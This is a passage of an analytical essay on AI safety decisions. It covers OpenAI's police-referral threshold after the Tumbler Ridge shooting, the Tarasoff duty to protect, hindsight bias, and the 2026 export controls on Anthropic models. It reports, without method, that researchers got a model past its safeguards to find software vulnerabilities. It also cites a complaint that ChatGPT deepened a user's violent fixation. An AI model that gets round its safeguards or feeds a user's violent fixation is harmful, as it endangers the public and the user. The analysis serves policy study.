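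The main argument for a high threshold was privacy. People tell ChatGPT things they might tell nobody else, and in August 2025 OpenAI was not reporting users at risk of self-harm to the police for that reason. The company also told the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the victims' law firm, Edelson. The argument has some merit, even though OpenAI has a commercial interest in its users' trust. Users who expect a visit from the police may stop confiding in the chatbot, which then couldn't direct them to help. Reviewers would also have less evidence for recognising dangerous users.

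By February 2026 OpenAI had loosened the criteria. O'Leary wrote that "several months ago" the company had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Its reviewers could now find a risk of imminent violence even if the user had not discussed a target, a means and a time. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025. *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed.

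"Several months" before late February would place the new criteria before the attack. If OpenAI had applied them to accounts it had recently banned, by its own assessment it would have reported Van Rootselaar while she was still alive. Rechecking old decisions after a rule changes is ordinary quality assurance of the kind Mashaw wanted from benefits agencies. It would have taken little work here, because the company only had to review users it had already banned for violence.

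OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly in June, since the attack came almost eight months later and the risk may well not have been imminent. If so, the rule was at fault. Imminence is a reasonable test for sending officers to someone's door within the hour, but a poor one for a person whose interest in violence persists for months. It is harder to say whether the risk was credible. A named target would make it more credible and her insistence that it was fiction would make it less so, though someone planning a real attack might well say the same.

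A lower threshold would also not have led OpenAI to report the second account unless it had noticed that account. If Mother Jones' description is right, the second account held more evidence than the first, and some of it was from much closer to the attack. Catching users who return after a ban might therefore have mattered more than the wording of the referral rule.

OpenAI has since described its procedure in more detail in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). The company says that automated tools flag accounts and trained staff read the flagged messages in context. The most serious cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental health experts advise on the difficult ones. OpenAI now writes that it notifies the police when a risk is imminent and credible, whereas it earlier wrote only that it "may" do so.

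Referrals have risen sharply. OpenAI announced in October that it had made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). That is a rate of about 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the Journal's figure. A looser threshold could explain much of the increase, but so could better detection or more users. OpenAI did not say what the police found in any of these cases.

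Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common than referrals for violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026 but gives no count of referrals for violence. US law requires companies to report this material when they find it, and a reviewer can usually recognise it from the image, whereas assessing a threat requires judging what someone intends to do.

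### Why most referrals would be false alarms

Even a very good reviewer would report mostly harmless people, because so few people who write about violence go on to attack anyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's systems escalate 10,000 accounts for close review, and 10 of them belong to people who will carry out an attack. Under a strict threshold, reviewers report 80 percent of the future attackers and 1 percent of everyone else; under a loose threshold, those figures rise to 95 percent and 10 percent.

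| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers reported (out of 10) | 8 | 9.5 |
| Other users reported (out of 9,990) | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Total referrals | about 108 | about 1,010 |
| Share of referrals that are right | 7.4% | 0.9% |
| Future attackers missed | 2 | 0.5 |

The share of referrals that are right depends on the base rate *b* (the proportion of escalated accounts that belong to future attackers), the share of attackers that reviewers report, *r*, and the share of other users they report, *f*:

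*b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is 0.001, so the harmless group is 999 times as large as the dangerous one. Even a small error rate among harmless users therefore produces many more referrals than the attackers do.

With the loose threshold, the developer misses only a quarter as many attackers, but it reports about 900 more harmless people to the police, or 600 for each additional attacker reported. A report doesn't guarantee that the police will prevent the attack. If they succeed one time in four, the developer makes about 2,400 mistaken reports for each additional attack prevented.

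By the break-even rule, that tradeoff is worthwhile if an attack does more than 2,400 times as much harm as a mistaken referral. An attack could easily do that much harm. If one mistaken visit in 10,000 led to someone's death, 2,400 visits would cause about a quarter of a death on average, and the Tumbler Ridge attack killed eight people. But the calculation leaves out the fear that a visit causes, the private messages that officers read, and the users who stop asking for help. The result also depends heavily on how the police behave. If one visit in 300 led to a death, 2,400 visits would cause eight deaths on average, as many as the attack did.

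The loose threshold could also make each report less useful. Officers who receive more than a hundred false reports for every correct one may reasonably stop treating them as urgent, and the chance of preventing an attack could then fall well below one in four. A small police force might not have the staff to follow up every report.

Better evidence would help more than either threshold. If reviewers could report 95 percent of attackers and still only 1 percent of everyone else, they would make about 109 referrals and miss almost nobody. OpenAI could get closer to this accuracy by asking clinicians about hard cases and by reading a user's conversations over several months. More than nine in ten referrals would still be mistaken, so the company and the police would need to respond in ways that do little harm to innocent people. OpenAI has begun to use milder measures. In July it started alerting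 parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account for violence, and in October it said ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seemed fixated on violence.

A company would struggle to tell which column of the table applied to it. If it learned of ten attackers among its users and had reported eight of them, its true rate of catching attackers could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent, a range that includes both thresholds. It could estimate its false alarms more easily if the police told it what they found, although some police visits that prevented an attack would look like false alarms.

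The Tumbler Ridge police had already visited the household several times over mental health concerns, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. A report from OpenAI might have changed how seriously officers took the case, or it might have led to one more visit with the same result.

### The duty to protect

American law does not usually require anyone to control another person's behaviour or to warn that person's potential victims. The best-known exception comes from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police detained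 Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Nobody warned her or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they realise, or should have realised by the standards of their profession, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. Therapists had objected that nobody can predict violence reliably. The majority replied that therapists need only use the skill that members of their profession ordinarily have. It also held that confidentiality must give way when keeping a secret would endanger others.

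California later narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn a neighbourhood about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child there. A 1985 statute protects psychotherapists from liability for failing to predict or prevent a patient's violence, unless the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

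Mark Stacey, the husband of one of the Tumbler Ridge victims, invoked the duty to protect in October 2026. On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. According to Infobae and *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026), they argued that the duty does not apply to them because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. OpenAI also contended that the First Amendment's free-speech protections cover conversations with a chatbot, and that ChatGPT is an online service rather than a product, which would defeat the product-defect claims.

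OpenAI is right that it has no therapist's licence, but that may not settle whether it had a duty to act. The *Tarasoff* court based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient, and the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI's relationship with a user is similar in the relevant ways. The company received the user's confidences, employed people to judge whether users were dangerous, and could cut her off. But a therapist chooses to treat a particular patient and gets to know that person, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and its staff read only a tiny part of what they write. A duty that arose from reviewing messages would also give companies a reason to review fewer of them, much as Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from looking for new risks.

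The lack of an identifiable victim may be a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. OpenAI says none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and the target Mother Jones reported was a shopping mall. A licensed therapist who had heard the same things might therefore have owed the victims no duty under California law. However, the plaintiffs have claims that don't depend on *Tarasoff*. One complaint, quoted in Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT "deepened the Shooter's violent fixation". That claim concerns what OpenAI's own system did, so it could survive even if the company had no duty to call the police.

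If a court did extend the duty to chatbot companies, OpenAI could no longer defend a decision merely by pointing to its own threshold. The court would ask what a reasonably careful reviewer would have done, just as Hand asked what a careful tug owner would have done about radios. But reviewing chatbot conversations is not an established profession with standards a court could consult, as psychotherapy was. A judge would have to borrow standards from therapists or threat assessment specialists, who usually know much more about the person they are assessing than chatbot reviewers do.

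A California court may never decide these questions, because OpenAI has asked for the cases to go to British Columbia, where *Tarasoff* would not bind the judge. Judge Corley is due to hear that request on 17 December.

### What the lawsuits have added so far

In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Corley largely refused OpenAI's request to keep the user's chat logs sealed. She found that the company had not shown compelling reasons to outweigh the public's right of access to court records, and that a "blanket" request was "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already published so much, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for the material to stay sealed. It had also cited British Columbia's privacy law and a US statute that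 restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, but Corley held that it had not shown that the statute covers ChatGPT.

The public will not see everything at once. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the parties must file the complaints on 8 December with only small redactions, such as removing instructions for making weapons. They have about three more weeks to propose what to remove from the full logs, which the province and the school district say run to more than 4,000 pages.

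The litigation's clearest contribution has been disclosure. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province. Once the logs are public, anyone can compare what the user had written by June 2025 with the threshold OpenAI says it applied. The September complaints also prompted Kwon to give a more specific account of who makes referral decisions than O'Leary had given the minister. Settling the dispute about Lehane would take internal messages or sworn testimony from the people who discussed the account, not just the logs.

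Journalists also deserve much of the credit. Within two weeks of the attack, The Wall Street Journal revealed the decision not to call the police, and Mother Jones published parts of the chats before the court released any of them.

It is harder to tell how far the lawsuits changed OpenAI's behaviour. The company had already loosened its referral criteria before any of the Tumbler Ridge families sued. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of returning users two days after Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa. Solomon, the AI minister, said after that meeting that "Internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake", according to AsiaOne's *Canadian officials express disappointment to OpenAI representatives in wake of school shooting*. The first suits followed in April. The count of referrals and the promise of a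 regular safety report came in October, when the company was facing dozens of suits and a great deal of political and press attention. Fear of liability probably had some effect, but nobody can yet separate it from the effect of political and press pressure.

No court has decided whether OpenAI had a duty to report the user, whether its reviewers were careless, or whether a report would have saved anyone. The lawsuits are also weak evidence of how accurate referral decisions are in general, because they arose from one case in which OpenAI decided against reporting a user who later committed a massacre. Hindsight bias could affect how a judge or jury sees the warning signs. People whom OpenAI reports by mistake seldom have comparable injuries to sue over, so litigation pushes companies towards more referrals, whether or not that makes their decisions more accurate.

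A statute could account for both kinds of error. In February, David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). Legislators would then choose how many mistaken reports to accept for each attacker caught, and every company would have to follow the same rule. To choose well, they would need to know what happened after earlier referrals. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027 and has promised to include "relevant data", but it has not said whether that will cover what the police found.

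## How well courts and regulators decide safety questions

Like developers, courts and regulators can be too strict or too lenient. A court can hold a careful company liable or excuse a careless one, and a regulator can block a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Courts mostly judge decisions after someone has been hurt, while regulators can act beforehand, so they tend to make different kinds of mistakes.

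### Judging a decision after the harm

People who know that a disaster happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how much this hindsight bias affects findings of negligence. Participants considered a city that could pay for a precaution to protect a riverside property from flooding. One group read the evidence as if at an administrative hearing, before any flood, and decided whether the city should take the precaution. A second group read parallel evidence as if at a trial, after the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had damaged the property. This group decided whether the city had been negligent.

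In the first group, 24 percent thought the precaution was necessary. In the second, which judged the city after the flood, 57 percent found it negligent for leaving the precaution out. A third group also judged the city after the flood, with instructions designed to counteract hindsight bias, and found it negligent about as often as the second.

Some of this reaction could be sensible. Suppose a safeguard on a model has either a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance of failing in a year, and both seem equally likely. If it fails in the first year, the chance that it was the weaker kind rises from 50 to 91 percent, so a juror would be right to think it was probably weak. But negligence depends on what the company should have known beforehand, when the best estimate of the failure rate was 5.5 percent. A juror who judges the company by what the accident revealed is misapplying the legal standard.

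The participants were not professional judges, but judges also show hindsight bias. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) found that federal magistrate judges who were told how an appeal had ended were more likely to think that outcome had been predictable. A developer that expects courts to judge it in hindsight may take more care than the law requires. That could partly offset its tendency to ignore harm to strangers, but nobody knows whether the two errors are close in size.

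### Whether agencies improve after losing in court

A court that decides cases imperfectly could still make an organisation's decisions more accurate if the organisation learns from losing. Researchers have looked for this effect in public agencies. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, followed cases that US federal appeals courts had sent back to agencies and found that the challengers won major changes in about 40 percent of them. Creyke and McMillan (2004), in *Judicial Review Outcomes*, traced people who had won court cases against Australian federal agencies and found that about 60 percent eventually got a favourable decision when the agency reconsidered.

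Neither figure measures how often the agency was wrong, because an agency may give way to end a dispute or repeat a bad decision with better reasons. The two studies also cover only cases that went to court, and the larger question is what happens in those that never do.

In *Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change*, Platt, Sunkin and Calvo (2010) compared the number of legal challenges against local authorities in England and Wales with central government's ratings of the authorities' performance. Increases in challenges tended to be followed by better ratings. This is encouraging, but the ratings covered the general quality of services, so an authority could improve its score without deciding individual cases more accurately. In *Judicial Review and Compliance with Administrative Law*, Halliday (2004) found that homelessness officers in three English councils still made unlawful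 decisions despite having been taken to court many times.

A developer would probably learn less from losing a case about a model release than a council would from losing one about a housing rule it misread. The council will apply the same rule again next week, but the developer may have withdrawn the model before the court rules on how it was tested. Rulings about procedure would stay useful for longer. If a court held that a company was careless to let its publicity staff overrule its investigators, that lesson would apply to every later model.

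### The chatbot cases so far

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with one of the company's chatbots. Conway declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether anyone had designed or tested the product carelessly.

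Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Such a claim depends heavily on what the company told its customers, so a state could win by proving that the advertising was misleading, without the court deciding whether the company should have released the model.

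As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled, after hearing the evidence, on whether a developer's safety process was adequate. The Tumbler Ridge suits have not reached that question. Courts therefore have no track record on AI safety decisions to check for accuracy.

### Reviewing procedure when the substance is too hard

A judge who reaches the question will have to assess technical work that few judges understand. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) describes how American courts have handled this problem with public agencies, and calls the problem the "capability-accountability trap". When a new technology causes problems, government needs experts to deal with them. But the more sophisticated the experts' work becomes, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to tell whether the experts are acting in the public interest.

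Caputo traces the trap to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Courts could not redo the calculations of such a commission, so over time they began requiring agencies to keep a written record, give reasons and make disclosures. A judge who cannot tell whether an air pollution model is right can still check whether the agency explained its choice and answered objections. Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted that he sided with the agency when he got too confused.

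Procedural review catches some errors, because an official who has to answer an objection may discover that it is correct. It can also create a great deal of work. Caputo gives the example of a recent revision to the US limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, during which the agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. Much of this effort goes into making the rule survive a lawsuit rather than getting the number right.

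Caputo proposes that courts defer to audits when reviewing agency decisions made with AI, such as awarding benefits. An agency would keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, data, error rates, stress tests, changes and the officials responsible for it. If an independent check confirmed that the agency had met set auditing standards, a court would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed. A change that significantly altered the system's results would require a new explanation and public notice.

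Caputo wants three sets of auditors: units inside each agency, outside government bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central reviewer for the most important systems. Caputo writes that internal auditors would not be enough because they may lack independence or share their colleagues' blind spots. The plan depends on auditing becoming cheaper relative to the systems it covers. Caputo concedes that if audit costs rise in step with the systems' complexity, the dossier will only add paperwork.

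A court could treat AI developers in a similar way, by asking whether a competent outsider had checked the safety process. The accuracy of its rulings would then depend on the accuracy of the audits. In Gujarat, auditors whom the factories chose and paid missed about two violations in three, while auditors under the reformed system missed about one in seven. If one AI safety process in five were deficient, and auditors never criticised a sound one, 14 percent of the processes that passed would be deficient with the first group's miss rate, and 3 percent with the second's. Deferring to auditors like the first group would repeat the mistake that Lauren Edelman saw judges make in employment cases.

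### The June 2026 interventions

Regulators can hire technical staff and act before anyone is hurt, so they should avoid some of these difficulties. The US government first made a serious attempt to control AI releases in June 2026, while it was still writing its own standard.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a threshold for designating a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models crossed that threshold. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance clearance.

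Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

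Lutnick relied on two provisions of export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers the risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence services. The law firm calls this use of the provisions novel. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and three of its published opinions indicated that using software remotely is not an export. The legal technology firm that sued over the controls argued that the letter exceeded the department's powers.

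Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that the government published neither the letter nor its reasons. The public learned most of what it knows from Anthropic and unnamed officials, who disagreed. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company for not taking the problem seriously. The article also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked for Fable 5 to be taken down within 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the evidence as verbal and the workaround as narrow.

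Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the strongest evidence that the controls were a false alarm. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case the Amazon researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including some much smaller ones, could produce that code too. If these findings are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere.

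Under the break-even rule, a 1 percent chance of danger justified waiting in the earlier example. If 99 percent of the harm would happen anyway because attackers could use other models, the chance needed to justify waiting rises to about 50 percent.

The government may have been worried about more than the demonstration. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that more serious bypasses were imminent. Weaker models could not have matched those, so the 99 percent figure would not apply. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a bypass that unlocked a wide range of the model's abilities. The controls might then have been a reasonable precaution on the evidence available, even though no such bypass appeared before they ended. Outsiders cannot judge whether they were reasonable without the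 government's evidence.

The controls harmed security as well as customers. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that those affected included the NSA, which was using Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that restricting foreign access shuts out allies' AI safety institutes, whose tests could have improved the evidence.

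On 26 June, Lutnick allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, writing that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). He withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him referring to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. The phrase could mean that Anthropic had reduced a serious risk or that officials had found the risk smaller than they feared.

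Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new automated filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, the new filter gave users more false alarms and very little extra safety.

The government handled OpenAI differently. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI had rated the model below its Critical threshold because it found that Sol, the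 most capable version, could identify flaws in two browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Binding letter under export law | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Initial access afterwards | Nobody; from 26 June, about 100 organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 partners |
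| Public explanation | Competing accounts from Anthropic and unnamed officials | "Mythos-like" capability, from an unnamed source |
| Government testing | Commerce Department researchers tested the old and new safeguards | The same department's testing centre evaluated the model |
| Changes | A new classifier | "Many changes", according to OpenAI's chief executive |
| End | Controls withdrawn on 30 June | General release on 9 July |

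The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did the testing in both cases, and its work is the best sign that the government's technical judgment was sound. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers agreed the company's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). But both companies wanted the restrictions lifted, so they had reason to be polite.

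It is unclear whether the government made a decision about GPT-5.6. Mills reported that it had given OpenAI a "green light" after testing and meetings. A White House official denied this and said release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". According to Quartz (2026), the restricted rollout went beyond the voluntary framework in the June order. Unless someone acknowledges making a decision, no one has to explain the standard behind it, and later officials cannot learn whether it was right.

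Anthropic said that the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a bypass, and that governments therefore had no agreed standard for when to act. It proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. A developer's proposal needs scrutiny, but a written standard like this would have let the two sides identify where they disagreed.

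Politics may also have affected the result. The Department of War was already in a legal fight with Anthropic after labelling it a supply-chain risk, and Just Security notes speculation that the government had singled the company out. OpenAI had consulted officials before its launch, which could explain why it was treated more gently. Caputo recounts that on 29 June the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, which makes a US regulator's independence harder to secure. A federal AI regulator might have no financial interest in a launch and still face pressure over which company to restrict.

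### What a public body can test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, is better evidence that public employees can evaluate frontier models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) called AISI's testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body. By then, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

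The institute's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that it built with an American security firm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike earlier tests, this one has no weakness planted for the model to find. The model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and has to take control of the research department's computers.

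AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 out of 12 times. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would do that only about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this test is probably higher.

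The results match OpenAI's own ratings, which had put GPT-5.6 Sol below the company's Critical threshold in June and GPT-6 Astra above it in September. This gives both ratings some independent support, although one test does not establish whether a model meets the company's definition. The results are weaker evidence on whether officials were right to delay GPT-5.6, because a model that cannot break into a well-defended network alone can still help criminals.

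The institute was also open about its mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network setup error that let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. The simulated company had no staff responding to the attack, and the testers had switched off a Windows security feature. The institute had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. That forecast was wrong, but it was specific enough that everyone could see the error and its size. Neither the US government nor most developers have given outsiders anything as easy to check.

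The institute depends on developers for much of this work. It tested versions of OpenAI's models that had their cyber safeguards disabled and were not available to the public, and it had yet to run Zero Energy on other companies' models. Its findings can also depend on which version a developer provides. The institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview before release, then received a newer version that performed better and completed both of the institute's simulated networks for the first time. An older or weaker version could lead even a very capable tester to the wrong conclusion.

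Testing is also only part of a release decision. The Zero Energy results appeared three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and they could not establish whether the public version was safe because the institute had tested the model with its safeguards off. The institute measured a danger accurately, but it did not have to decide what anyone should do about it.

### Enforcement, and who has to prove what

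No frontier developer appears to have received a public penalty under either California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act by early December 2026. The California law had been in force for eleven months. The European Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, and such investigations usually take much longer. The lack of penalties could mean that companies were complying, that officials had not detected violations, or that investigations were still under way. It does not show how accurately either authority would decide a contested case.

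Congress has not settled who should decide such cases at the federal level. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that all three leading developers have published plans for federal legislation. Anthropic had said in its statement on the export controls that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In October Politico published a bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

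Such a rule would have prevented the June letter, or at least forced Lutnick to show his evidence to a judge. It would also make it hard to stop a model when tests are inconclusive, because the side with the burden of proof would then lose. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. Tests clearly show that 59 are safe and 1 is dangerous, but leave 40 in doubt, including the other 4 dangerous ones. If the government has to prove danger, all 40 are released, including the 4 dangerous ones (false clearances). If the developer has to prove safety, all 40 are held back, including 36 safe ones (false alarms).

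Whether it is better to put the burden of proof on the government or the developer depends on how much false alarms and false clearances cost. If each false alarm costs $10 million and each false clearance costs $990 million, errors cost a total of $3.96 billion when the government bears the burden and $360 million when the developer does. If each false clearance costs $90 million instead, the two totals are equal.

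Much also depends on how a court interprets "imminent catastrophic risk." The government could almost never win if it had to show that a catastrophe would probably happen, but if it only had to show a real chance of one, it could sometimes block a model that was 3 percent likely to cause one. The word "imminent" makes the "real chance" reading harder to defend when a danger might take months to appear. Americans for Responsible Innovation's own plan uses a similar test for emergency orders, but lets officials halt the model before they go to court.

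The developer also holds most of the evidence. To prove its case to a judge, a government needs the model, a version without safeguards, and the company's internal test results. A law that put the burden of proof on the government without giving it a right to this evidence would leave officials unsure about many dangerous models, because the developer would have little reason to help them.
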